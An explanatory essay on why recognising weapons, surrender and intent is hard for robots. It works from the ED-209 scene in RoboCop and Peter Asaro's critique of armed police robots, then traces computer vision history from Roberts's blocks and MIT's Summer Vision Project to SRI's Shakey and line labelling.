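# Why robots find it hard to recognise weapons and intent, and why the difficulty was underestimated

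## What a robot must recognise before it can obey a simple rule

Many machines that work near people follow conditional rules. A factory arm stops if someone comes within one metre; a security camera raises an alarm if someone carries a gun. Engineers call a machine that permits or forbids actions by explicit conditions a rule-based safety system. Such a rule takes a minute to write, but to apply it the machine must first establish from its cameras and other sensors whether the condition holds. This requires perception, which means turning sensor readings into a description of what is there, where it is and what is happening. In the 1960s, some researchers expected to solve parts of vision in a summer, but the work took decades. This mismatch later became known as Moravec's paradox, the observation that it was easier to make machines pass tests of adult reasoning than to make them see and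 move like a one-year-old.

Rules about weapons show the difficulty well because they involve both what a person is doing and what the person means by it. A scene in Paul Verhoeven's satirical film *RoboCop* (1987) contains an order short enough to examine closely, though fiction is not evidence about real robots. An executive presents a seven-foot police robot, ED-209, to a corporate boardroom, and a junior colleague named Kinney plays the criminal. Kinney points a pistol at the robot. Filmsite's *RoboCop (1987)* gives the robot's reply: "Please put down your weapon. You have 20 seconds to comply." Kinney throws the gun on the floor, but the robot steps forward and tells him he has fifteen seconds. It counts down, declares that the penal code now authorises physical force, and kills him, which the executive calls a glitch.

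### Eight judgments in one order

As a rule for a machine, the order comes to something like this: if a person is armed, tell the person to put the weapon down; if the person is still armed twenty seconds later, shoot. A human guard would apply it without noticing any steps. A machine needs an answer to each of these:

1. Find the person. The boardroom also contains furniture, a scale model of a city and a good many other executives.
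2. Find the object. A pistol is small, and the hand that grips it covers much of it.
3. Decide that the object is a weapon, and not a phone, a drill or a toy.
4. Decide who holds it. A gun and a man in the same picture do not yet make an armed man.
5. Notice that it has left the hand. This is a change, so the machine has to compare one moment with the next.
6. Keep track of it while something hides it. A gun that slides under the table and a gun that goes into a jacket pocket both vanish from the camera's view, and only one of those men has disarmed.
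7. Decide whether dropping the gun, or throwing it, counts as putting it down.
8. Judge whether the person has given up. He may have a second gun, or he may be about to dive for the one on the floor.

A robot that is good at each of these eight judgments can still be a bad guard, because small error rates add up quickly. If it gets each judgment right 95 times in 100, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all eight right is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. At 99 per cent each, the chance is about 92 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent (bad light spoils several judgments at once) and some mistakes don't affect the outcome.

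Fans have argued about which judgment ED-209 got wrong. A contributor to TV Tropes' *Fridge / RoboCop (1987)* points out that the robot said "put down" and Kinney threw the gun away, so its sensors never registered the motion it had asked for. A contributor to Movie Mistakes' *Robocop* blames the boardroom's thick carpet for muffling the sound of the gun landing. The first explanation implies that the robot's definition of compliance was too narrow, while the second implies that the definition may have been fine but the robot relied on the wrong sensor. It is also possible that the robot registered everything correctly and the countdown continued because nothing in the program made it check the condition again. A witness in the room would have seen the same thing in all three cases, so an investigator would need a log of what the robot had registered at each moment to tell them apart.

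### Objects, actions and intentions

The eight judgments require different kinds of recognition. Recognising an object means identifying what a thing is, and one photograph is often enough. Recognising an action means identifying what is happening over a stretch of time. A still picture of a hand just above a pistol could equally show someone picking it up or putting it down, and an observer needs to see the seconds before and after to tell which. Recognising an intention means identifying what a person is trying to achieve. No length of film shows this directly, so an observer has to infer it from the person's behaviour, the situation, and some idea of what people in such situations usually want.

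In the draft paper *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, Peter Asaro (2016) of The New School in New York considered the problem of designing a police robot, largely to argue that nobody should let such a machine use force. He started from the killings of unarmed people by American police. Even in recognising guns, which looks like the easy part, Asaro expected a neural network trained on them to do no better than humans at telling real ones from toys, since anyone can remove the orange tip that marks a toy. Police shootings have taken place even in playgrounds and in the toy section of a Wal-Mart, where one would hope the setting would lead an officer to assume first that a gun was a toy.

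A deeper problem is that whether something is a weapon depends on how it is used, not on what kind of object it is. A hammer or a walking stick is a weapon while somebody is using it as one. A robot that counted every cane and crutch as a weapon would treat disabled people as permanently armed. Asaro observes that to sort these cases, a machine would have to understand how the object could cause an injury and whether the person meant to cause one. The third judgment on the list, which looked like plain object recognition, can therefore include a judgment about intention.

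People can also disagree about what an action means. A man who reaches into his pocket may be fetching the identification an officer has just demanded, but some expert witnesses are willing to testify that the same movement could mean he has a weapon. Asaro's strongest example is the trial over the beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police. Experts went through the video frame by frame and argued that King posed a threat as he lay face down, because his ankle moved when an officer struck him. The movement was clearly visible, and the disagreement was over whether it was a gesture, made in order to get up and fight, or just his body's reaction to being hit.

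An armed person is not necessarily a threat. Asaro mentions Sikhs who carry religious knives, Pashtun shepherds with rifles, and Americans who openly carry guns where it is legal. Disobedience is not a reliable sign of a threat either, since police have shot deaf people who failed to follow spoken orders. A threat can also end. If a suspect throws up his hands and shouts "Don't shoot!", the robot must reduce its use of force, even though some suspects will exploit this to fool it. The law of war similarly protects fighters who surrender. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, a journal article on the same subject, Asaro (2016) accepted that designers might well build a system to recognise that gesture. He thought everything else in the legal guidelines on force would be harder, and he called for a moratorium on designing robots that use violence against people.

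Asaro also thought in 2016 that picking out intentional threats was nearly impossible for current and foreseeable machines. That forecast predates today's large image and language models and needs checking against later developments. The analysis of what the judgments involve depends less on the date, because a toy gun without its orange tip is still just as ambiguous.

### Predicates, thresholds and errors

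A predicate is the condition in a rule that must be judged true or false before the rule can apply, such as "is armed" or "has put the weapon down". A program treats the predicate as having a definite answer, but perception usually supplies a number. An object detector, for instance, marks regions of an image and gives each a label and a confidence score, so its output for Kinney's hand might be "pistol, 0.83". To turn that score into a yes or a no, somebody has to choose a threshold, the confidence score above which the detector raises an alert. From the same image, the program would judge Kinney armed with a threshold of 0.8 but not with one of 0.9.

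A detector can raise an alarm when nothing is there (a false positive) or miss a real case (a false negative). Lowering the score needed to trigger an alarm generally means fewer missed weapons but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless guns always score higher than everything else. Which error is worse depends partly on what the machine does next. A false positive wastes a minute if the alarm only summons a guard to look at a screen, but it kills someone if the alarm fires a cannon. It also depends on how the designer phrases the condition. If the condition is "is armed", a false positive kills an innocent man. If it is "has put the weapon down", the fatal error is a false negative, which is how Kinney dies if the robot's perception was at fault.

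Asaro asks how designers should make a robot judge whether a person is determined to do harm. Should it assume the worst or the best? Should it act on its best estimate, even if uncertain, or wait until it is sufficiently certain? And should engineers decide how much certainty is sufficient? In ordinary policing the officer on the spot decides, but if a robot follows a preset threshold, whoever set it has made that decision in advance, without seeing the person.

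The base rate, which is how often the thing being looked for occurs among the cases examined, also matters. In an invented example, a hundred thousand people walk past a camera, and ten of them carry guns. The detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every hundred of the rest. It produces nine true alarms and about a thousand false ones, so less than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the same detector were at the door of a shooting range, where most people carry guns, nearly every alarm would be real. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how common weapons were in the test and how common they are where the machine will work.

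A robot with perfect eyesight could follow the rule exactly and still kill someone unlawfully. Under the United Nations principles of 1990, which Asaro takes as the minimum standard, police may use firearms against people only in the face of a grave threat to life or limb, and only when milder means would not be enough. The rule uses "armed" as a stand-in for such a threat because it looks easier to detect. Asaro adds that a robot has no right of self-defence because it is not a person, so damage to it does not justify killing anyone. By that argument, ED-209 would not have been justified in shooting Kinney even if he had kept the pistol aimed at it for the full twenty seconds, unless he was about to turn it on somebody else. Judging whether he was about to do that would again mean judging his intentions.

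### Three meanings of "this needs advanced AI"

People who say that such recognition needs advanced AI can mean quite different things, and historical evidence that supports one of these claims may count against another.

One possible explanation is that recognition needed much more computing power. Researchers may have had roughly the right methods early on, but their machines were too slow and too small to run them on real images in reasonable time. If so, recognition should have improved roughly as fast as the hardware did, without a major change in approach, and ED-209's makers mainly needed a faster processor.

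Another claim is that recognition has to be learned. Nobody can write down what a pistol looks like from every angle, in every light and partly covered by any hand, so the program must learn the pattern from many examples. If that is right, hand-written recognisers should have stalled even on fast computers, and the big improvement should have come with training data. The two claims are hard to separate in practice, because learning from millions of images also takes a great deal of computing. But they differ over what a researcher with a modern computer and no training data could have achieved.

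The most demanding kind of recognition requires broad knowledge of people and situations. A robot must know about shops to judge that a man in a toy aisle is probably holding a toy, and something about people to judge that a man who has thrown away his gun and raised his hands wants to live. Researchers half-jokingly call such problems "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all the others. Similarly, a machine could solve an AI-complete problem only if it had general intelligence, and could therefore solve the rest as well. An early use of the term is in Erik Mueller's doctoral dissertation on daydreaming, from 1987, the year *RoboCop* was released.

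The analogy is loose, because complexity theory deals with formally stated problems and "has this man given up?" has no formal statement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has proposed calling a problem AI-complete if humans can solve it and every other AI problem can be converted into it efficiently, but nobody has carried out such a conversion for recognising surrender. In practice, people who call a problem AI-complete are expressing a belief about how hard it is. Such beliefs have an uneven record. Computer vision as a whole and machine translation were both once standard examples, and large language models now translate as one task among many. Their success alone does not show whether translation never needed general intelligence or the models have a good deal of it.

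The same ambiguity will arise with weapons and intent, so the three claims should be tested separately for each judgment. Finding a pistol on a bare table might take only learned recognition, even if judging surrender takes knowledge of people. Three changes since the 1960s each test one of the claims: computers became enormously faster, detectors that learn from examples replaced hand-written ones, and general models became able to take in video and answer questions about it in words. The review of this evidence starts with what researchers expected before any robot had a camera.

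## The 1950s and 1960s: why seeing looked like the easy part

Artificial intelligence became a field of research in the mid-1950s, and its first successes came in tasks that educated people find hard. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. Other programs played checkers and occasionally beat their designers. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that a geometry program proved theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students. By 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT could solve algebra problems written in simple English.

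Much of this work relied on search. A proof or a game is a sequence of steps, so a program can generate possible steps and check where they lead, but there are far too many to check. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey submitted in October 1960, Marvin Minsky put the move choices in chess at some 10¹²⁰ and warned that better hardware alone would not be enough. Programmers therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search. One such rule is to compare the current position with the goal and choose a step that reduces the difference. This rule is not specific to logic, so its success with proofs suggested it might also work for engineering design or business decisions.

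People had also believed since Aristotle that reasoning was the glory of the human mind, and the early programs seemed to confirm it, Pamela McCorduck recalls in *This Could Be Important*. Many of the young researchers thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought, according to a history quoted by Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. If so, a machine that could reason like a logician should have had little trouble with tasks a toddler can do.

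Machines could already recognise some simple shapes, too. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell a 0 from an A. Minsky described the simplest way to read print, which is to adjust each character to a standard size and position and then compare it with a stored example of every letter. This suits print because every A in a typeface comes from the same die, so the printed copies differ mostly in blur and smudges. Cups have no such common shape, and neither do pistols half covered by a hand. Minsky knew that harder cases would require programs to divide complex objects into parts and describe how the parts were related.

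### What Simon and Minsky predicted

In 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, in which he said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". They made four predictions for the next ten years, which are reprinted in the Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

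None of the four predictions involves seeing or moving. A chess program doesn't need to see the board if somebody types in the other player's moves. It is unclear whether Simon left out seeing and moving because seeing looked too easy to be worth a prediction, or only because he was talking about the work he knew. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. In the email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again.

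Simon addressed seeing in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. Its most famous line is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes a less famous judgment from the essay, that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs" than from duplicating the brain's problem-solving, which Simon thought would probably take less than a decade. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that required flexible senses and hands, or legs that could cross rough ground.

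At least one of the field's founders, Simon, did not think seeing was the easy part. He got the order of difficulty right but expected progress too soon. In the same essay, he expected machines to have the technical capacity for every human function in an organisation, including those that require sight, in much less than twenty-five years.

The British mathematician I. J. Good placed the difficulty even lower on the scale of intelligence. In a 1962 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Good suggested that the main problem might be to give a machine as much latent intelligence as a small lizard, though the lizard is "totally unable to play draughts". A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, but getting from the baby to Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

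Minsky's forecasts were about intelligence in general. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine attributed a more extravagant forecast to him, that a machine would be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car in three to eight years. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust this quotation. Minsky denied having said it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

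Not all researchers shared the founders' optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent expected it to take more than fifty.

### How Roberts's program found blocks in a photograph

Simon's essay distinguished two ways to make a machine work in a complicated world, which were to give the machine the means to adapt or to simplify the world. The first influential program for interpreting photographs of solid objects simplified the world. *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963), Lawrence Roberts's doctoral thesis at MIT, showed how a computer could work out from a photograph of some blocks where each one stood in three dimensions. *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems* (Mackworth, 1976) explains the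 method clearly.

Roberts began by turning the photograph into a line drawing. His program compared the brightness of neighbouring points, marked the places where it changed sharply, and joined the marks into straight lines.

A separate program interpreted the drawing using models of a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It could stretch a model along any of its axes, turn it, move it, and join models face to face to build more complicated objects. Even three models can produce far too many pictures to try them all, so Roberts relied on features that many of the pictures share. Stretching a cube does not change how many sides its faces have or which faces meet at a corner, and small changes of viewpoint rarely change which faces the camera can see. The program therefore looked for regions with three, four or six sides, and used the way they met to pick a likely model.

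It then calculated how that model would have to sit in the world to produce those lines. Stretching, turning and moving a model amounts to multiplying the coordinates of its corners by a matrix R, which the program does not know yet. Taking the photograph amounts to multiplying the result by a matrix P, which it does know, because P describes the camera. The whole step from model to picture is therefore

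H = RP.

The program pairs at least four corners of the model with points in the drawing and calculates H from them. With more than four pairs, it finds the H that fits best and measures the mismatch. If the mismatch is large, the program rejects the model and looks for another. Otherwise, R = HP⁻¹ gives the block's shape and position, except for its distance from the camera, because a small block nearby and a large one further away can produce the same picture. The program works out the distance by assuming that the block's lowest face rests on the ground. It then deletes the lines that belong to this block and repeats the process on the rest.

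Roberts's approach was a real achievement, and Mackworth still called it dominant thirteen years later. But each step depends on assumptions. The line-finder needs lighting that makes adjoining faces differ in brightness, because two equally bright faces have no visible edge between them. It also needs plain surfaces and a plain background, since a printed label or the edge of a hard shadow produces lines that don't belong to any block. The interpreter needs flat faces, shapes it can build from three models, a known camera and objects that rest on something. A pistol in a man's hand violates most of these assumptions because it has curved parts, fingers cover some of its outline, and it is held well above the ground.

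Researchers knew that they were simplifying. Mackworth explains that they thought a world of flat-faced solids was the simplest one that still contained everything essential about seeing, such as lighting, support, and objects that hide one another. Once programs could handle that world, researchers could move on to what he called "the fuzzy world of teddy bears". The blocks preserved geometry but removed the variety of things and of the ways they can look, so the plan was reasonable if geometry, rather than variety, was the hard part of vision.

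### The Summer Vision Project

Three years after Roberts's thesis, MIT's artificial intelligence group planned to go from blocks to household objects between July and August. Seymour Papert (1966) set out the plan for the group's summer workers in *The Summer Vision Project*, a short memo dated 7 July. The system would divide a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", a step Papert called figure-ground analysis. It would also describe the shape and surface of each region, which he thought was inseparable in practice from finding the regions. The final goal, object identification, was to name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

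Papert wanted the system to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders in July. The objects would not overlap in the picture, each face would have a uniform colour or texture different from its neighbours, and the background would be plain. The first priority for August was the same kinds of shape with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, or a cylindrical battery. After that, the group would extend the system to "objects like tools, cups, etc."

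Roberts had worked from lines, and Papert proposed to work from surfaces. He divided the programming like this:

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Measure colour and texture from three colour-filtered light readings | Speciner, with Gosper |
| Choose the measurements that suit the scene | Simpson |
| Find connected regions with a constant surface | Sussman |
| Keep account of regions found and areas already examined | Lamport |
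| List each region's size, boundary points and neighbours | Sussman and Lamport |
| Trace each region's outer boundary | Sussman, consulting Greenblatt and Gosper |
| Divide the boundary into segments and describe their curves | White, Geffner and Simpson |
| Detect shading, highlights and changes in texture | Benjamin and Speciner |
| Identify the objects and direct the whole system | Henneman, Guzman and Sussman |

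The program was to identify objects using rules that each paired a pattern with an action. If a region's listed properties matched the pattern, the program would carry out the action, which might change the list or call another part of the system. Papert's example pattern describes a cylinder. One face has a smooth convex outline (the round top, seen at an angle). The other has four sides: a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite sides parallel. A programmer could write a similar description for a brick, and in principle for a hammer. Since people would write the rules by hand, this was a plan for written rather than learned recognition, as distinguished earlier.

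The project has since become a standard joke about overconfidence. *The summer vision project*, a 2023 blog post by Jayatilaka, describes it as a plan to solve most of the open problems in computer vision in one summer. In another common version, Minsky asks an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it sees. When a colleague circulated the story on a laboratory mailing list, Turk replied, in *50 years of computer vision* (2016), that he had heard Minsky tell a class that they "were not so naïve". According to Minsky, the project had a specific, limited goal, and Sussman was in charge because the group wanted a fresh perspective.

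Minsky had an obvious interest in telling it that way, and Turk's report is second-hand, but Papert's wording supports Minsky's account. Papert described the aim as "a significant part of a visual system", and he chose the task partly because it could be split into parts that people could work on separately. His document was a work plan for one group, and it didn't estimate how long the rest of vision would take. The plan is poor evidence that MIT expected to solve vision in a summer, and even weaker evidence of what the whole field believed.

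The August goals are harder to excuse. July's scenes were close to what Roberts had already managed, but cups and tools vary endlessly in shape, and Papert allowed only a few weeks to progress to them. He seems to have thought that recognising them was just a matter of adding descriptions to the vocabulary. The legend exaggerates what the group promised, but they did badly underestimate how much harder it would be to recognise cups than bricks.

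One of the programmers was Leslie Lamport, later famous for his work on distributed computing. That October he wrote *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966), 25 pages of documentation that begin by assuming that a square array of numbers describes the scene. In a later note on the document, Lamport recalled programming in Lisp for a vision project at MIT that summer. He did not remember the document, though it appeared to describe programs he had written, and he judged it to be of no technical interest. His recollections suggest that he did not think he was about to solve vision, but they are too thin to show what anyone else expected.

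The group soon became more cautious. In February 1967, *Vision Memo* (Minsky, 1967) still proposed basic software for the work, down to what should happen when a program reads a value from outside the picture. The group's *1968–1969 Progress Report* called a visual system flexible enough for real-world problems a "deeper—and incompletely understood" goal.

### Why introspection misleads

Able researchers underestimated the difficulty of recognising a cup partly because people cannot observe their own process of seeing. Someone who proves a theorem can usually report many of the steps, including the false starts, and Newell and Simon built human heuristics into their programs. People who look at a cup are not aware of any such steps. Asked how they know it is a cup, they will mention the handle and the rim, but most of the work of seeing is already done by the time they notice those features.

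Judging how much light an object reflects is a good example. Black ink reflects perhaps a twentieth of the light that falls on it, and white paper about four-fifths. But direct sunlight can easily be a hundred times brighter than the light in a living room, so ink on a page outdoors can send several times more light to the eye than blank paper does indoors. People still see the ink as black and the paper as white, without noticing that they have corrected for the lighting. A camera records only the light that reaches it. A programmer who writes the rule "pistols are dark" means dark after that correction, so the machine can't apply the rule until somebody works out how to program the correction too.

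This caused particular trouble for early AI because of how the field had defined its task. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, rested on the conjecture, quoted by Rodney Brooks, that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, most researchers at first considered their ignorance of how humans think a minor problem that they would overcome within years.

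Simon had the same kind of mind as everyone else and still ranked the eyes above the brain in difficulty, so introspection cannot fully explain why seeing looked easy. Newell later called the story that reasoning was easy a myth. Introspection better explains why even people who expected seeing to be hard could not tell how hard it would be. To estimate a programming job, you list the steps and guess the time for each. Papert could do this for tracing a boundary, because anyone can say what that involves. For identifying the object, he wrote down three names and left room for rules that the group would add as it went along.

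## 1966 to 1985: what happened when robots were given cameras

In 1966, the year of MIT's summer project, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California began building Shakey, a robot that would look around, plan and act. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range-finder on top and wire "cat-whiskers" that detected bumps. It had no arm and could move things only by pushing them. A large separate computer controlled it, first by cable and later by radio.

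The group's ground rules, which Nilsson reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (1984), excluded extensive research on visual recognition. The group considered seeing one of the most important problems in designing such machines, but thought existing methods were "more than adequate" for rooms complicated enough to test the robot's planning. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), Peter Hart, one of the builders, recalls that the group found very little usable technology and had to start its own work on vision. The group had known that seeing was difficult, but overestimated how much of the problem other people had already solved.

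### Shakey's painted rooms

The group made up for the robot's poor sight by simplifying its surroundings. Shakey's half-dozen rooms contained large boxes and wedges with nothing printed on them. The builders painted neighbouring faces of these objects in contrasting shades. They started with black, but the range-finder needed reflected light, so they switched to red, which still looked dark to the camera. Evenly spaced fluorescent lights and pale walls removed most of the shadows, and a dark strip along the bottom of each wall marked where the floor ended.

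Shakey usually ran short programs that answered particular questions, such as where a box stood, rather than analysing a whole scene. According to Nilsson, the program for finding a box pointed the camera at the box's approximate position, used its map to work out where the wall met the floor, and erased everything above that line. It divided the rest of the picture into patches of similar brightness and identified the floor by looking for a large, bright patch near the bottom. The patches that touched the floor near the middle of the picture were probably faces of the box. The program used their lower edges to find the box's bottom corners, then calculated where the corners were by assuming that the box stood on the floor.

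Shakey's planner, STRIPS, worked with a list of logical statements about the rooms, such as which room a box was in. For each action, it stored the conditions that had to hold beforehand and the statements the action would add to or delete from the list. Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. STRIPS searches for an action that would put the box in room 1 and finds "push the box through the door", which requires the robot to be in room 2. It then searches for a way to get the robot there and finds "go through the door", whose conditions already hold. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back.

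The group also designed a test of what would happen when the list was wrong. Someone would put an extra box in front of a door on the robot's route. The robot would photograph the obstacle, add it to the list, and try the same general plan with a different door.

The planning work lasted well, and researchers were still citing A*, the group's method for finding shortest paths, more than 45 years later. Vision gave the most trouble, even in rooms designed for it. To check that a path was clear, a program looked for changes in brightness on the strip of floor ahead. The builders had chosen floor tiles with no detectable markings, but when they first ran the program, it picked up the tiles' texture at steep camera angles and raised false alarms. They could fix this by ignoring very short changes in brightness, but shadows and reflections still caused mistakes. STRIPS treated every statement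 on its list as true, so a mistake like this could lead to a logically correct plan for avoiding an obstacle that wasn't there.

Shakey's builders wrote that perhaps the most important result of their vision work was an appreciation of how complex real-world vision could be. They called their first step towards a general ability "very small indeed". Hans Moravec (1998, *Shakey the robot*), who built a rival robot at Stanford University, thought Shakey had a clever reasoning program that depended on weak vision. On a very good day, the robot could carry out a plan over a period of hours.

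### Labelling the lines in a drawing

Adolfo Guzman's program SEE, written at MIT in the late 1960s, could analyse pictures of blocks without a stored model of every basic shape, which Roberts's program had needed. It grouped the regions of a line drawing into bodies, using clues from the corners. Where three lines meet in a Y, for instance, the three regions around the Y probably belong to one body. A T often marks a place where one body is in front of another.

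In 1971, David Huffman in California and Max Clowes in England independently worked out the geometry behind these rules of thumb. They considered objects with flat faces, exactly three of which meet at each corner, and left out shadows and cracks. Each line in a drawing can then be one of four things. Two are a convex edge, like the outer edge of a box, and a concave edge, like the place where a wall meets a floor. The other two are boundaries where a body hides whatever lies behind it, with the body on one side of the line or the other.

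Take a cube that hangs in the air with one corner towards the viewer. The drawing is a hexagon with a Y inside it. At three of the hexagon's corners, an arm of the Y meets two lines of the outline, and the three lines together look like an arrow, with the arm of the Y as its shaft. Three lines with four possible labels each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, but real objects can produce only three of them:

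| Shaft of the arrow | The two outer lines |
|---|---|
| Convex | Both boundaries |
| Convex | Both concave |
| Concave | Both convex |

The cube's outer lines separate it from the background, so they are boundaries. Only the first row fits, so the shaft must be convex. The same argument works at the other two arrows, so all three arms of the Y are convex. A Y-shaped corner also has 64 conceivable labellings, and "all convex" is one of the five that are possible. The drawing therefore has a consistent interpretation, in which the middle corner sticks out towards the viewer. A drawing with no consistent labelling shows an object that cannot exist under these rules.

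David Waltz extended the method to shadows and cracks in his 1972 doctoral thesis at MIT, using more than fifty kinds of line. His program listed the possible labels at each corner, then repeatedly deleted any that didn't match a possibility at a neighbouring corner. Surprisingly, the added detail often made drawings less ambiguous, because shadows gave the program more to check. Often a single interpretation remained.

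SRI planned something similar for Shakey, using patches of a picture instead of lines. Each patch would get a score for each possible name, and a table would list which things could be next to each other. In one invented example, a patch looks most like a door, but none of the plausible names for the patch around it can border a door. The program therefore chooses the name with the next-highest score, a sign on a wall. In another invented scene, using the scores alone would have misnamed half of the ten patches. When Nilsson's colleague Richard Duda described this method, the group had not yet written the programs to measure the scores from a real picture.

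Line labelling also needed a clean drawing, which a camera does not supply. The *1968–1969 Progress Report* describes Arnold Griffith's measurements of brightness in a photograph of three dull white cubes under a lamp. The outer edges stood out well against the dark background, but the brightness also changed at shadows, cracks, spots of dirt, and places where one cube reflected another. The edges between two faces of the same cube sometimes gave only small signals. If the line-finder missed one of those edges, SEE might merge two objects or split one. A labelling program would also fail, because an arrow that loses its shaft looks like a different kind of corner, with a different list of possible labels.

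Minsky and Papert, who wrote the report, called the history of edge-finding "long and inconclusive", and most earlier attempts at analysing scenes "rather fruitless". They blamed the usual sequence of steps, in which a program cleaned up the picture, found edges, grouped them into objects and named the objects. Mistakes at each step carried over to the next. Besides, a program often can't determine whether a mark is an edge without first identifying the object, which it was supposed to do from the edges.

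Their remedy was to let the later steps guide the earlier ones. If an outline had a notch, for example, the program could go back to the picture and check for a line running inwards from there. This meant checking tens of possible lines instead of thousands, and checking for a line in a particular place is easier than finding every line without such guidance. The method worked because the program was designed on the assumption that it was looking at blocks. Recognising a hammer in the same way would require comparable built-in knowledge about hammers.

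### Why one picture fits many scenes

Better line-finding could not remove the ambiguity that Roberts had met, in which a small object nearby and a large one further away look the same. In a simple camera, the size of an object's image is

image size = focal length × object size ÷ distance.

A camera with a focal length of 50 millimetres forms an image 5 millimetres long of a 20-centimetre pistol 2 metres away. A two-metre model of the same pistol, 20 metres away, forms an image of the same length. At any distance, an object of the right size would form the same image, so infinitely many objects could have produced the picture.

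Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and a small change in the data changes that solution only slightly. Otherwise it is ill-posed. In 1985 Tomaso Poggio, Vincent Torre and Christof Koch argued that many of the basic problems of vision are ill-posed, including recovering shape and distance from images. To get a single answer, a program has to add assumptions about the world.

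Shakey's programs, like Roberts's, assumed that things stand on the floor. Suppose a camera one metre above the floor points straight ahead, and the bottom of a box appears on a line of sight that drops 10 centimetres for every metre of distance. That line reaches the floor after 10 metres, so the box is 10 metres away. But a pistol held 2 metres away and 20 centimetres below the height of the camera would appear at the same point in the picture. A program that used Shakey's assumption would place the pistol on the floor 10 metres away and calculate that it was a metre long.

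The *1968–1969 Progress Report* describes a program by Berthold Horn that recovered the curved surface of a sphere from its shading. The program assumed that the sphere was the same colour all over and that the light came from a compact source. A program can also find distance by comparing two views, but only if the surfaces have visible detail it can match. Horn's method therefore suits plain surfaces, where comparing views fails.

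David Marr, a neuroscientist who joined the MIT laboratory in the 1970s, separated such issues into three levels of explanation in *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death. The first level covers what a system computes and why the computation is valid, the second the representations and steps it uses, and the third the hardware. For Shakey, the first level includes the assumption that boxes stand on floors, the second includes dividing the picture into patches, and the third is the computer. A faster computer would still have given the wrong distance for the pistol, because the error is at the first level.

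Marr also wrote that almost nobody in the 1960s had realised machine vision was difficult. His claim is too sweeping, given what Simon and the SRI group wrote at the time.

### Critics and the laboratories' replies

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had argued since 1965 that the field was stagnating. He thought some kinds of intelligent activity were beyond any digital computer, and that research was already close to the limit. One of his examples was a robot at MIT, which had an electronic eye and a mechanical hand and took minutes to pick up a block. He wrote that a more flexible arm would need even longer calculations, so the prospects for a machine that could play ping-pong were poor.

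Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long and angry memo. He explained that the delay came from the robot's eye, which the group had chosen because it was easy to program. They had already cut the delay to a tenth while Dreyfus's paper was in press, and different equipment could reduce it to a fraction of a second. The same robot had also caught a ball. Papert also arranged for Dreyfus, who had mocked chess programs, to play against a new MIT program, and the program won.

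Papert's more serious objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the performance of very small ones. He asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Later events vindicated him, since digital computers now play chess, recognise faces and translate, all tasks that Dreyfus, by Papert's account, had placed near or beyond their limit. Papert's example of a robot catching a ball was weaker. He noted that the robot could catch it because a ball is "a visually simple object", so the catch is little evidence about whether robots could recognise cups or pistols.

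The memo also shows how much Papert's views had changed since his plan for the summer of 1966. He now wrote that a machine needed knowledge of light, shadows, perspective and the laws of stability to see, and that this might be too much for one programmer with one computer of the time. He thought the main barriers to a mildly intelligent robot were shortages of money and talented people. He still seems to have expected that enough of both would solve the problem.

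The laboratory was similarly cautious and confident in its funding proposals. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, told the American defence research agency that current systems worked well only in "artificially and geometrically clean" scenes. They wanted a system that could analyse a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, but admitted that theirs was not ready. They also wrote that programs hardly approached a small child's competence at tasks that required an understanding of space, time or people's desires.

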